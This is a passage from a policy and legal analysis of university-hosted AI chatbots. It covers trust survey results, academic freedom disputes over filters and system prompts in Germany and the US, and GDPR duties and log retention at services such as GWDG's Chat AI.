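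Rules about purpose are the hardest to apply, because the same request can serve a permitted purpose or a forbidden one. Paderborn University's *WebAI Portal Betriebsregeln* ("operating rules") prohibit using the chatbot to grade student work. A lecturer who pastes in an essay and asks for its three main weaknesses may be grading it or preparing a tutorial.

Such a rule still has some value, since a conscientious lecturer can learn the university's position from it. A broad ban on objectionable content gives much less guidance, and an operator that never looks for breaches can still cite it to exclude someone for another reason.

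### What a university's name does to trust

Terms and disclaimers rely on users treating answers with suspicion, but the university's logo may make them less suspicious. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 526 students and employees at a large German university, conducted between March and May 2025. The 116 respondents who used both the university's chatbot and ChatGPT at least once a month answered the same questions about each.

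By default, the campus chatbot sent questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud, a model ChatGPT also used at the time. The university added its own page with its name and colours, kept chats out of model training and fixed the system prompt as "You're a helpful assistant." The university warned users about false information only on the login page, whereas ChatGPT displays a warning below the text box throughout the conversation.

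The 116 people rated both systems on scales from 1 to 5. "Hallucinations" are false statements that a model presents as fact:

| Average rating | Campus chatbot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 |
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 |
| Perceived hallucinations | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Cautious behaviour towards hallucinations | 4.18 | 4.13 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, and the gap in privacy concerns was the largest. The difference in caution was not significant, but answers to the caution questions correlated poorly with one another, so this result is weak evidence either way. The pattern was the same among the 68 people who had never switched the campus chatbot away from GPT-4o.

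Users worried less about privacy with the campus chatbot than with ChatGPT, which was partly justified because the university had stronger safeguards. Their belief that it hallucinated less is harder to justify. Hannig and colleagues asked both chatbots 50 questions that invite common misconceptions. The campus chatbot gave false answers to 25 and ChatGPT to 19. In a second test, with 10,000 examples, the campus chatbot was slightly better at recognising hallucinations, with 71.9% correct against 70.1%. The six-answer gap in the first test could easily be chance, so it does not establish that the campus chatbot was worse, but neither test gives any reason to think that it made fewer things up.

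The logo and the missing warning are both plausible explanations, but a survey cannot establish either. That would take an experiment that randomly assigned people to versions with and without each feature. The respondents used the campus chatbot mainly for study and work, and ChatGPT for private purposes too, so they may have seen different kinds of mistakes. They also always rated the campus chatbot first. Among people who used only one of the two systems, the difference in trust disappeared.

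People who trusted their university more also trusted ChatGPT more, and the campus chatbot's advantage over ChatGPT was about the same whatever they thought of the university. This counts against institutional loyalty as a simple explanation for that advantage. Many people also knew little about the campus chatbot. In a test of five statements, one of which falsely claimed that the university had trained the models, about 22% got everything right and 15% got nothing right.

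If people trust GPT-4o more behind a university's logo, they may do the same with a smaller open-weight model that makes more mistakes. The study did not examine that case, but a university that hosts such a model should take the possibility seriously. Hannig and colleagues recommend a permanent warning in the chat window, and extra alerts when someone asks for medical, legal or financial advice or enters personal data. An older chat page at the University of Münster already had a permanent warning, which told users not to rely on the chatbot for high-stakes decisions and noted beside the model's name that content might be inaccurate or false. Such a warning is easy to add, though users may stop noticing it after their first few conversations.

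## Academic freedom: whose freedom, and what it asks of a campus model

UC San Diego bars hateful material from its chatbot whatever the user's purpose, and Karlsruhe does not. Academic freedom is the usual reason for preferring Karlsruhe's approach. It means scholars may choose their questions, research, publish and teach without interference or punishment from authorities who dislike the results. But it gives scholars a weaker claim over a university's equipment than over their own lectures and books, and academic freedom also belongs partly to the university.

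### Researchers, teachers, students and the university

German universities distinguished *Lehrfreiheit*, a professor's freedom to do research, publish it and decide what to teach, from *Lernfreiheit*, a student's freedom to choose a course of study. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four other states, said in *Urofsky v. Gilmore* (2000) that Americans who had studied in Germany wanted to remodel their own universities on German lines. In 1915, the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) adapted *Lehrfreiheit*, largely to win professors some independence from lay trustees and administrators.

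A researcher may need a campus chatbot to process material that a filter blocks, a teacher may want it to behave differently in one course, and a student may want to explore an opinion that the system prompt discourages. The university wants to decide such matters without orders from a minister or a legislature.

These interests often conflict. The AAUP quotes the legal scholars William Kaplin and Barbara Lee, who found that American cases in the 1950s and 1960s set professors and their universities against the state, while most cases since the early 1970s have set professors against their universities. The computing centre acts for the university, so a professor who objects to the centre's filter is in dispute with the university. If a ministry had ordered the filter, the professor and the university might be on the same side.

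### The law in Germany and the EU

Under Article 5(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, art and scholarship, research and teaching are free, but freedom of teaching does not release anyone from loyalty to the constitution. Unlike many other basic rights, this one has no clause that lets parliament restrict it for ordinary reasons. A public body that limits research has to point to another constitutional value, such as other people's dignity or privacy, and weigh it against the freedom of research. Scholars can invoke the right against the state and against their own public university, and the university can invoke it against the state.

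Under Germany's framework act for higher education, teachers decide the content and methods of their courses, while university bodies may regulate the organisation of teaching and the examinations. The act also allows students to develop and express their own scholarly opinions.

Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires that scientific research be free of constraint and that academic freedom be respected. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice applied the article to a Hungarian law aimed at the Central European University, and held that it also protects universities as institutions. However, the Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, so a German scholar complaining about a filter would rely mainly on the Basic Law.

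### The law in the United States

American professors have a detailed professional code on academic freedom, but their legal rights are much less certain. The AAUP's *1940 Statement of Principles* gives teachers "full freedom in research and in the publication of the results", as long as they perform their other academic duties adequately. It also gives them freedom to discuss their subject in the classroom. Many universities have adopted the principles in bylaws, contracts and union agreements, and professors there may be able to enforce them. Professors at private universities may have only a contract to rely on, because the First Amendment's protection of free speech restricts only the government.

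How far the Constitution protects a professor's academic freedom at a public university depends largely on the region. A majority of the Fourth Circuit, seven of twelve judges, held that if the Constitution protects academic freedom beyond the free speech rights of every citizen, that right belongs to the university and not to individual professors. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, took a position more favourable to professors in *Pernell v. Lamb* (2026). It does not treat academic freedom as an independent constitutional right, but gives it real weight when balancing a professor's speech against the university's interests as an employer and as the body that decides what its courses contain. Students also took part in the case, and nobody disputed that their rights depended on the professors'.

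### Whether a restricted chatbot restricts research

A university that turns down a scholar's request for a particular model does not stop their research if they can use another one. A computing centre with three graphics cards has to leave out most models, just as a library doesn't buy every book. German law generally gives professors a claim to the basic equipment they need to do research or teach at all, but not to a machine of their choice.

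The facts behind the Fourth Circuit's 2000 judgment fit this argument well. Virginia had forbidden state employees to view sexually explicit material on state computers without written approval, and six professors at public universities sued. The court noted that they could still use their own computers, and that the record showed no instance of the state declining a request for approval. The AAUP's *Urofsky v. Gilmore, 216 F.3d 401 (4th Cir. 2000)* describes a 1998 brief in which the association argued that the law inhibited professors' use of the internet for teaching and research.

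The court reasoned that professors who look something up for work do so as employees, and that a state may direct how its employees work. On that reasoning, the six professors would probably have lost even if they had had no other computer to use, although having one makes the law look mild.

Scholars with confidential data often can't turn to another tool in place of the campus model. A scholar who has promised interviewees that their transcripts will stay on university machines can't paste them into ChatGPT at home. Unless a university laptop can run a good enough model, the campus service may be the only lawful option. The AAUP's *Academic Freedom and Electronic Communications* (2013) quotes a related warning from the legal scholar Robert O'Neil. Universities have always had some control over what scholars read because they choose what their libraries hold, but O'Neil considered their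 power to deny access "vastly greater" when they control the gateway to the internet.

The reason for a restriction also matters. A university that can't afford a larger model has made a financial decision that affects every discipline. A filter blocks requests because of their content, which most affects people who study violence and racism. Because filtering takes extra computing, a lack of resources can't justify it, so the university needs another reason.

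### A filter blocks a scholar of extremism

Suppose a sociologist has interviewed former members of a far-right group and collected thousands of posts from its forum. The interviews must stay on the university's machines, but the campus filter rejects parts of several interviews and many of the posts.

The sociologist's claim is against the university, even if a shared computing centre runs the filter, because the university chose that service. At a German public university, Article 5(3) would require the university to justify the block. Courts there usually ask whether a restriction has a legitimate aim, helps to achieve it, goes no further than necessary and is worth the harm it does. Protecting a first-year student in distress and refusing to help someone plan an attack are both legitimate aims. But a filter that treats the sociologist like everyone else probably goes further than necessary,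 because the university could exempt one research project and still protect the student just as well.

In Virginia the sociologist would probably lose, because the Fourth Circuit treats work on state computers as something the state may direct. That precedent is not entirely secure, since in 2011 the same court refused to treat a North Carolina professor's columns and speeches as unprotected employee speech. But a request to a campus chatbot looks more like using equipment than like writing a column, which is the professor's own expression.

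The AAUP wrote in 2013 that filtering software against "harmful" or "controversial" material has no place in higher education, and called it especially insidious because users often cannot know what it has kept from them. Librarians had this problem with Primo, whose error messages were uninformative. But the AAUP was thinking of web filters, which hide existing documents. A language model can also write new instructions for building a weapon, so an absolute rule against filtering is harder to defend here. The AAUP's more general standard, that universities should define any restriction narrowly and state it precisely in writing, is easier to apply to chatbots.

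A university that copied Virginia's written approvals, which look like a reasonable compromise, would also copy two faults. The head of the agency, rather than someone who knew the field, had to decide whether a project was genuine research. The approvals were also open to public inspection, and a sociologist who studies violent groups may have good reason not to publicise the work.

A proportionate rule would confine the default filter to a few serious categories and exempt a project once someone who knows the field confirms it is real. That person should not judge whether the topic is worthwhile. The university should answer within days, keep its answer confidential, give written reasons for any refusal and allow an appeal. Students need the same route. Virginia's law applied only to employees, but a campus filter would also restrict a master's student writing about the same forum.

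### A teacher wants a model that withholds answers

A statistics lecturer wants a course assistant that gives hints but no solutions. The computing centre offers one general chatbot with a fixed system prompt and does not let teachers create assistants.

In Germany the lecturer has a respectable claim against the university, since whether the model gives hints or answers is a question of teaching method. The professional argument is similar in the United States, where the AAUP's *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* (2025) calls it the "prerogative of educators" to determine the best pedagogy in a given context. American courts would probably be less helpful to the lecturer. The Eleventh Circuit confirmed in 2026 that universities may manage their employees and make ordinary decisions about the curriculum, and choosing which software to support looks like such a decision.

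The university may have good reasons to refuse when teachers ask to build their own assistants. Assistants need support, may contain copyrighted or personal material, and can start to behave differently when the operator replaces the model. These reasons justify a cap on the number of assistants or a quick check before one goes live. Preferring uniformity is not enough to justify either, particularly as widely used chat software already lets teachers build assistants.

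Dotan, Parker and Radzilowicz (2024) made a broader case against uniformity in *Responsible Adoption of Generative AI in Higher Education*. They drew on a semester of discussions at the University of Pittsburgh, held mostly with professors and administrators through a 29-person committee, three focus groups and a survey. They concluded that the top-down rules common in companies conflict with academic freedom and with professors' role in running a university. They proposed six points for people to consider when making their own decisions about AI, though they accepted that central rules are sometimes warranted. A computing centre cannot hand over every decision in this way, because somebody has to set the default, but it can easily let the lecturer decide whether statistics students get hints or answers.

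The lecturer's claim is much weaker if the aim is to stop students from getting solutions anywhere on the service. The operator would have to remove the general chatbot for everyone taking statistics, who would then also lose it for their own reading and for other courses where the teachers may want them to use it. A lecturer may forbid outside help with assessed work if the examination rules allow it, but that authority doesn't extend to everything else a student wants to ask.

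A proportionate rule would let teachers set up assistants for their own courses, within limits on cost and data, and would block the general chatbot only on exam computers during supervised tests.

### The freedom not to use AI

Requiring every course to use the university's tutor would interfere with teaching methods just as much. In an AAUP survey, 15% of respondents said they had to use AI. The AAUP wants professors, staff and students to be able to opt out without a burden or any harm to their working or learning conditions, and it wants professors to be free to refuse assessments that rely on AI.

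*AI is an Academic Freedom Issue*, an essay in a newsletter from the AAUP's academic freedom centre, shows why a teacher might object to software that seems merely convenient. The essayist taught writing at Virginia Tech in the early 2000s and at first welcomed Blackboard, a system for course materials and marks. But its ever-present grade book drew attention to grades, which the essayist was trying to play down, and the system seemed to weaken students' ability to plan for themselves. The essayist eventually stopped using it for almost everything but announcements, possibly against university policy.

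The essay concludes that there must be room to reject AI at both the institutional and the individual level. But when a university refuses AI on everyone's behalf, it overrides individual choice, and the sociologist with thousands of forum posts loses a research tool. Academic freedom supports each scholar's refusal, and for the same reason it counts against imposing that refusal on colleagues. A university may decide that hosting a model is too expensive or uses too much electricity, but it shouldn't present that decision as defending the freedom of scholars who wanted the model.

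Students' right to decline has limits too. A course on language models can reasonably require students to use one, much as a chemistry course requires laboratory work. In a philosophy seminar, the teacher could usually offer an alternative assignment with little extra work. Hosting helps with the common objection that students should not have to give their data to a company to pass a course. It does not address the concern of students who think they will learn less by writing with a chatbot, and a university that has just bought expensive hardware may be tempted to pressure them to use one.

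Staff who are not academics mostly have to rely on protections other than academic freedom. The Library Freedom Project's *Critical AI in Higher Education Toolkit* (2026), a guide for library workers who are sceptical of AI, describes a university where a director sent subject librarians questions and prompts to get their help training an AI research assistant. The librarians asked what the exercise was for and got no reply. Their grievance was fair, but it concerned their working conditions more than their freedom to research or teach, so employment law and union contracts are better suited to it. The Library Freedom Project reports that some unions have won contract language against overbroad use of AI.

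### A government or a university president wants a political line

Florida's Individual Freedom Act barred public university instruction that promoted any of eight ideas about race, sex or national origin. One was that people are inherently racist because of their race, and another was that merit and objectivity are racist. Professors could criticise these ideas or discuss them "in an objective manner", but not endorse them. A university that knowingly failed to correct a violation could lose a year's performance funding, which for the University of South Florida was just over $73 million.

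On 7 July 2026, the Eleventh Circuit upheld a preliminary order that stops Florida from enforcing these rules against the professors who sued. The state had argued that because it pays professors, what they say in class is its own speech. The court answered that the government has plenty of ways to promote its viewpoint, but "puppeteering every university professor" is not one of them. One judge dissented, and the dispute may not be over. The American Center for Law and Justice, a conservative legal group, has urged the Supreme Court to take Florida's view.

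The US federal government has tried to influence models more directly. In July 2025 an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. Neither the order nor the Florida case concerns a model that a university hosts, so predicting how a dispute over one would go requires some extrapolation.

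If a state board ordered its universities to list Florida's eight ideas in the system prompt and tell the model never to endorse them, a professor could not simply cite the Eleventh Circuit's ruling, which protected what professors say in class. The state would probably argue that a public university's chatbot produces government speech, and the First Amendment lets a government choose its own message. A disclaimer like UC San Diego's could weaken that argument, because a university that disowns its chatbot's answers can hardly claim them as official speech when it wants to control them. The professor would have an even stronger case if the order also altered an assistant the professor had built for a course, because the state would then be changing the course material to suit its own viewpoint.

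In Germany, the university could invoke Article 5(3) against a ministry that gave such an order, and scholars could invoke it against a university president who did so. Some limits would still apply. Public bodies have to treat political parties equally, so a university may stop the chatbot on its public website from recommending one. This doesn't justify blocking a political scientist who has the model draft a speech for each party to compare them. The AAUP draws a similar distinction for email and websites. It accepts that a state may bar public employees from using a university website to run for office or raise campaign funds, but not that the state may discourage them from expressing political preferences.

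An instruction to "be neutral" can do harm because it is vague. The Eleventh Circuit objected that Florida's broad and imprecise wording would leave professors and students guessing which speech broke the rules. A system prompt that demands neutrality on abortion or Gaza is just as imprecise. The model's answers will follow some interpretation of neutrality, but users who have never seen the prompt cannot tell which one, or even that there is an instruction.

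University leaders can reasonably decide what a chatbot for applicants says on the university's behalf. A proportionate rule would allow that but keep political instructions out of the service used for research and teaching. If the law requires such an instruction in that service, the university should publish the wording and say who ordered it.

### Dependence on vendors, and on the computing centre

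Political pressure can also reach a university through its suppliers. Friedl (2026), in *Was bedeutet digitale Souveränität für Universitäten und Hochschulen?* ("What does digital sovereignty mean for universities?"), starts with the case of Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. Friedl writes that Microsoft deactivated Khan's email account after the United States sanctioned him. The court now intends to replace Microsoft's software with OpenDesk, an open-source package developed by a German state-owned company.

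Friedl, writing in the legal newsletter of Germany's research network, argues that universities risk their academic self-determination when they depend on vendors. A vendor can switch a service off, raise the price until nobody can afford it, or charge so much for moving data that customers stay. Data protection law may also prevent a German university from using an American teaching tool, and even a lawful tool may fit badly with the university's language and academic culture. In 2013, when the services in question were mostly email and storage, the AAUP similarly warned that an outside provider may effectively set and change policy without consulting the campus IT department or the faculty.

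Hosting a model removes much of this dependence, but a computing centre can restrict scholars in the same ways. It can withdraw a model during a project, set a system prompt that nobody may change or add a filter without telling anyone. Friedl concedes that universities can also lock themselves into systems they build, and argues that autonomy comes from being able to choose, switch or pay, not from ownership alone. By that standard, a scholar with public data and three commercial models to choose from may be freer than a colleague with one campus model and no say over its filter.

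Even so, who runs the filter matters legally. Under Article 5(3), a public university owes a sociologist in Göttingen a duty that OpenAI does not. When a German university hosts its own model, its scholars can therefore invoke a constitutional right against its decisions about blocking and defaults. A professor in Virginia gains less from the same change because, on the Fourth Circuit's reading, any such right belongs to the university that installed the filter.

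## Data protection and what the service records

A university that hosts its own model does not have to send students' questions to OpenAI, but it must still comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The GDPR applies whenever an organisation processes information about an identifiable person. Passing a name through a model counts as processing, even if the computer discards it a second later.

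### What the GDPR asks of a host

Guttenberg, Kram and colleagues (2026), in *Datenschutz bei KI-Projekten in der bayerischen Verwaltung* ("Data protection in AI projects in the Bavarian administration"), list what the GDPR requires of Bavaria's public bodies when they use AI. A public body needs a legal basis and a defined purpose. It may use only the data that the purpose requires, and it has to keep that data secure, delete it in time and tell people what it does with it. These requirements apply whether or not a vendor is involved. According to the guidance, building data protection into a finished system is usually difficult or impossible, which is a problem for services that began as one person's project.

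Universities disagree about the legal basis for processing personal data, even within North Rhine-Westphalia. The University of Münster's *Privacy Policy for the Use of UniGPT* and Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg's *Privacy Notice for KI:connect@H-BRS* rely mainly on the university's public task of teaching and research. Universität Paderborn's *Informationen über die Verarbeitung personenbezogener Daten bei der Nutzung der KI-Chat-Benutzeroberfläche* (2025) relies mainly on consent. Consent is the weaker basis, because it has to be voluntary and a student who needs the chatbot for a course can hardly refuse. Users also cannot consent on behalf of the people they write about.

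The purpose for which a university collects records limits what it may do with them later. If a computing centre records usage to send bills, an examiner can't simply search the same records for students who used the chatbot during a take-home exam. That would be a new purpose, which needs its own justification.

When processing personal data is likely to create a high risk to people, the GDPR also requires an impact assessment, which is a written analysis of those risks and the measures against them. A university that plans to keep and search the conversations of 40,000 people almost certainly needs one, though a service that discards every conversation might not.

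People named in prompts also have rights. If a historian pastes an interview with a genocide survivor into the chatbot, the survivor can ask the university what it holds and, in many cases, have it deleted. Unless the service stores no prompts, the operator may have to search other people's conversations for the survivor's name. Paderborn passes prompts to outside operators without the user's identity, which protects the user but works against the survivor. The university concedes that nobody can then pick out a particular user's prompts at those operators to answer a request for access or deletion.

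Lawyers disagree about how far an operator is responsible for personal data that users enter unasked. The Bundestag's *Transparenz- und Erklärbarkeitsanforderungen der KI-Verordnung und der Datenschutzgrundverordnung beim Einsatz von KI* (2025), a research paper on AI in schools and other educational institutions, describes the dispute. According to some German courts, some state authorities and much of the legal literature, an organisation does not "collect" data that someone sends it without being asked, such as an unsolicited job application. One legal scholar, Meyer, argues that this reasoning does not apply to generative AI. Meyer's view seems safer for a university to adopt, since a chatbot's operator invites people to write whatever they like.

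Bonn-Rhein-Sieg prohibits users from entering any personal data about other people. A student who asks for help with an email to a named professor breaks this rule, as does a researcher who enters an interview transcript. The University of Münster's terms are more practical. They let users give its local models information that the university classifies as confidential, but not strictly confidential, and limit external models to public information. A researcher there therefore gets some benefit from the local hardware.

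### Who is responsible for Chat AI

Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and follows its instructions. When one computing centre serves many universities, it can be the controller for some users and a processor for others.

GWDG names itself as the controller in its privacy notice for Chat AI. The English version uses the heading "Data Processor", but the text below it cites the GDPR's definition of a controller, and only the German version is binding. The University of Duisburg-Essen names itself as the controller for the same service at the same web address, and says GWDG operates it on the university's behalf.

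Contracts probably explain the difference. According to *Die KI-Services der GWDG* ("GWDG's AI services", Boehme 2025), institutions sign a data processing agreement even if they only want the open-weight models that GWDG hosts itself. They also sign a service agreement and name their data protection officer. A university that has signed is the controller for its members, while GWDG is presumably the controller for people whose institution has no data processing agreement. A student in Essen who wants to know what the service holds should therefore ask the university, although the records are in Göttingen.

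RWTH Aachen University runs the chat portal for Bonn-Rhein-Sieg. It replaces the user's identity with a pseudonym and forwards the question to GWDG or OpenAI, depending on the model. Bonn-Rhein-Sieg is the controller, and RWTH Aachen, GWDG and OpenAI are its processors.

A contract does not settle the roles completely, because under the GDPR they depend on who actually makes the decisions. Duisburg-Essen's description of the stored data matches GWDG's almost word for word, including the retention period, so it appears that GWDG designed the record-keeping and the university adopted it. This is sensible, since few universities would design it better on their own. As controller, however, Duisburg-Essen has to be able to justify the design and ask for changes.

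The two notices also differ on the research partners that host some of Chat AI's models. GWDG's notice mentions only a research contract with them, whereas Duisburg-Essen's also mentions a data processing agreement. A processor may not pass the data of the university's members to another processor without such an agreement.

### What GWDG stores, and where requests go

For every request, GWDG stores the date, the user ID and the length of the request and the answer. It keeps this record for a year for billing. A separate log of visits to the website includes the IP address, browser and operating system. When people use the models GWDG hosts itself, it never permanently stores their questions or the answers. The conversation remains only in the user's browser.

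In its FAQ, GWDG describes the record differently, saying that it stores usernames, timestamps and the models people requested to monitor the load and improve the service. Billing is an odd reason to keep individual records about the self-hosted models, which are free to anyone with an Academic Cloud account. Monitoring the load is a more plausible reason, but daily totals would be enough for that. According to the University of Potsdam's *Data Protection Declaration GPT.UP*, the university keeps technical logs and user data for seven days, and after that only in anonymised form. GWDG and its client universities should therefore explain the choice to keep records for a year.

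A usage record can be revealing even without the content of the conversations. It might show that an employee used the chatbot while on sick leave, or that a student sent 30 long requests on the day of an exam.

Other parts of Chat AI have different rules:

| Route | What leaves GWDG | Who stores the content |
|---|---|---|
| GWDG's own models | Nothing | Nobody, once the model has answered |
| Models at Leibniz University Hannover's IT centre | The conversation | Nobody, once the model has answered |
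| Models at research partners | The conversation, without user details | The notice does not specify |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud | The conversation, without user details | Microsoft, for up to 30 days if its system detects attempted misuse |
| Web search | A query written by the model | Possibly the search company |
| Arcana, a searchable document collection | Nothing, if a GWDG model answers | GWDG, until the person who uploaded the documents deletes them |

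Users can easily send more than they intend when they switch models. The browser sends the conversation so far and any "memories" the user has created with each request to an external model. A historian who uses a local model to discuss a survivor's interview and then switches to GPT for a better summary also sends the earlier messages to Microsoft. GWDG calls these requests anonymised because it removes the user's details, but the interview may still identify the survivor.

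Web search carries a smaller but less predictable risk. Users must switch it on, and the page shows a privacy warning. The model's output then determines whether a search runs and what the query is. If someone asks the model to look up a private individual, it may send the name to Google, behaviour GWDG describes as "precisely the intended functionality".

Arcana is the main exception to the rule that GWDG keeps no content. A lecturer who uploads 80 student essays to make them searchable creates a permanent collection, and anyone with access to it can retrieve the essays' contents.

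GWDG's promise not to store prompts also covers only GWDG. Universität Paderborn sends requests to GWDG's models through its own chat page, which saves conversations unless the user deletes them or selects a temporary chat. The University of Münster keeps conversations until the user has not logged in for six months. HIFIS, the Helmholtz Association's IT service platform, promises in its post *Looking for a GDPR-friendly Large Language Model?* that Blablador keeps no logs at all. This presumably means no logs of content, since the service has to count requests to limit heavy use. Ahmed and colleagues report that Nebula's gateway counts tokens and active users but deliberately does not record conversations. A user therefore has to check both the chat page and the model's host to find out whether anyone is storing a question.

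### Personal data in the model itself

The weights may contain personal data too, because a model can memorise passages of its training text and repeat them. In *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* ("Personal data in large language models"), Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), who work for Germany's federal data protection commissioner, give the example of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. They advise assuming, when in doubt, that training data of this size still contains personal data. This does not prove that a particular model has memorised any of it, but a university would be unwise to call a model anonymous without evidence.

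A university that downloads a model did not choose the training data, but it may still have to ask where the data came from. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Its *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) sets out how those authorities should judge an organisation that deploys a model whose developer processed personal data unlawfully.

If the model still contains personal data, the authority should assess the developer and the deployer separately, and ask whether the deployer made an appropriate check before using the model. That check should consider the source of the data, including whether it came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found that the developer broke the law. How thorough the check must be depends on the risk to the people in the training data.

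If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the developer's breach of the GDPR does not make the university's use unlawful. The university must still comply with the GDPR when it processes prompts. The EDPB also warns that asserting that a model is anonymous is not enough.

Most open-weight developers publish too little about their training data for a university to check properly where it came from. A computing centre can still read the model's documentation, look for decisions against the developer and keep a dated note of what it found. Apertus allows a more thorough check because its developers published the means to reconstruct the training data.

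Even a careful check would not remove every risk. An authority can order a developer to delete a model if a milder measure would not be enough. The EDPB notes that the developer may then have to notify organisations that deploy the model, but a developer that lets anyone download its weights may not know which organisations those are. Much of the opinion concerns "legitimate interests", a legal basis that public universities cannot use for their public tasks.

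Later German guidance fills part of this gap. The federal commissioner has published a guide to AI for the federal administration. The law firm Loschelder (2026) considers the guide useful for companies too. State universities can also consult it, although it does not address them directly. Guttenberg and colleagues describe their guidance as a snapshot, because the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025.

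### Someone reports a threat

Suppose a student tells campus security on Friday that a flatmate wrote to the chatbot on Tuesday about shooting people at the physics institute. The university knows who allegedly wrote the threat but not the exact words. In a second case, a tutor receives an anonymous photograph of a screen on which someone has told the chatbot that they plan to kill themselves. Here the university can read the message but doesn't know who wrote it.

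An operator's earlier decisions about what to store limit what it can find out later. Bonn-Rhein-Sieg deletes conversations within 14 days. UC San Diego keeps them for 90 days after the last activity, and UC Irvine stores prompts, answers and uploaded files for up to 12 months. Users of all three services can delete their conversations sooner.

| What the operator stores | The flatmate | The unknown writer | Cost in privacy | Effect on researchers' confidence |
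|---|---|---|---|---|
| No content (GWDG's own models) | Dates and lengths of requests | A list of people who used the service that day | A year of usage records | Small, if they trust the promise |
| Content for 14 days, separate from names (Bonn-Rhein-Sieg) | Nothing, unless someone breaks the separation | Possibly the full conversation, but no name | A breach could expose two weeks of conversations | Moderate, because copies of confidential material exist for a time |
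| Content for months, linked to accounts (UC San Diego, UC Irvine) | The conversation | The conversation and the account, if staff can search everyone's chats | Staff, hackers or investigators could read months of conversations | Large for anyone who has promised confidentiality |

If GWDG stores exact message lengths, it might be able to identify the unknown writer after all, by looking for a single account whose series of requests and answers matches the lengths of the photographed messages. Using billing data this way might save a life, but it could also expose a whistleblower whose conversation had leaked. A university that never wants to use its records this way could round the lengths before saving them.

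Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg relies partly on a contract to keep names separate from prompts. The university acknowledges that linking them would be possible in principle, but the contract forbids it and nobody has built the link. The university also has no access to individual chats. The police might get the flatmate's conversation more quickly from the flatmate or their browser. If they demanded it from the service, the outcome would depend on what Aachen could technically retrieve and what a court ordered.

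Full logs help most with the unknown writer, because the university may be able to identify the person from them. They help less with the flatmate, because a threat-assessment team or the police would want to speak to the flatmate whatever the log contained. They don't help with messages that nobody reports unless the university also has people or software reading conversations.

The law limits a university's access to logs even in an emergency. The GDPR allows an organisation to process personal data to protect someone's life, but a message about suicide reveals health information, which the organisation can process on this ground only if the person is unable to consent. Another law may permit access, and the university should find out which one before an emergency happens.

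The drawbacks for researchers are easier to underestimate because they are spread across everyone who never makes a threat. The sociologist who interviewed former members of a far-right group may have promised that only the project team would see the transcripts. A full log creates a second copy outside the team's control, which investigators might demand. If researchers respond by returning to personal ChatGPT accounts, the university has less control over the data than before. In the survey by Hannig and colleagues, privacy was the campus chatbot's largest advantage over ChatGPT, and keeping logs for a long time would reduce that advantage.

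Without logs, however, an accusation is hard to disprove. According to Justus Liebig University Giessen's *Data Protection Policy for JLU aiChat*, the IT centre cannot trace which user sent which prompt or open a chat that the user has not shared. Yet Giessen's terms allow it to suspend a user on reasonable suspicion. A wrongly accused student can show the conversation but cannot prove that they did not delete another.

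### Checking and storing less

An operator can respond to a message without storing it. For example, a filter can show a student in crisis the counselling service's phone number and then discard its result. The number helps the student immediately, which a log would not. Without a record, however, the university cannot follow up. Some people will also see the number because they asked about a novel or a psychology paper, but this does little harm. The operator could count these alerts each month without saving names, which might help the counselling service plan its hours.

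As a compromise, a university could log only blocked requests, much as Microsoft logs suspected misuse of its OpenAI models. With about 1,150 blocked requests a day, as in the earlier Münster illustration, a 30-day log would contain some 34,500 requests, about 33,000 of them harmless. Adding that illustration's second, more capable check would reduce the total to about 4,650. Either log would be much smaller than a full one, but a larger share of it would be sensitive, because it would collect questions about suicide, extremism and sexual violence, including questions from people who study these subjects.

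If an operator keeps such a log, it should limit access to a few named people, delete entries within a few days and record every time someone opens an entry. Staff councils have a say over systems that can monitor employees, so the operator would need to involve them.

The chat software HAWKI lets a service save conversations that the operator cannot easily read. HAWK Digital Environments' *Encryption* explains that the user's browser encrypts a private chat before the server stores it, and that the server never receives the key in readable form. In either of the reported cases, the operator could find only unreadable text, but the writer could open the conversation for a counsellor. The user also gets a backup code in case they forget their passkey.

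According to HAWKI's developers, the browser sends the server a second, unencrypted copy of a message for the model, because the model could not answer otherwise. Their claim that the server never has access to unencrypted messages is therefore overstated. An operator who altered the software could record the unencrypted copy. The encryption protects saved conversations from theft and snooping, but users still have to trust the operator with new messages.

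Users could also choose to donate conversations for purposes such as helping the operator find wrong answers or needless refusals. Ahmed and colleagues report unresolved questions, including whether to restrict logging to certain places or times, whether users should be able to remove sensitive passages first, and how to use summaries without violating privacy, trust or power relations. A student may find it hard to refuse a request for their chats from the lecturer who marks their work, so someone else should make the request and the lecturer should not learn who agreed.

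Donated conversations are good evidence about quality, so an operator that has them loses one of the better arguments for logging everyone. But they don't help find a person who makes a threat and wants to stay hidden. Boehme lists a separate tool for collecting feedback and training data among GWDG's plans for Chat AI. Keeping that tool apart from the ordinary chat page would make the choice to donate clearer to users.

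For most campuses, the best default is probably for the operator to store no message content and for the service to respond automatically to messages about self-harm. Some threats will then be untraceable. A university that finds this unacceptable should tell users plainly that it stores their conversations, and give researchers with confidential material a separate route that does not store theirs.

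### Protection levels and public records in California

The University of California sorts information by how much harm its disclosure or alteration could cause. UC San Diego's *Responsible AI, Privacy and Hosting* gives the four levels:

- **P1, minimal:** public information.
- **P2, low:** internal information that is generally not public.
- **P3, moderate:** information such as student education records, personnel records and some personally identifiable information.
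- **P4, high:** information such as protected health information, payment-card data and Social Security numbers.

UC San Diego has approved TritonGPT for information up to P3 within an approved assistant or service. The office responsible for the information still decides whether a particular use is allowed. When a model runs on the university's own hardware, requests and answers stay in an environment the university manages. UC San Diego's *TritonGPT Privacy Statement* adds that some assistants may use commercial services such as Microsoft Azure under University of California contracts.

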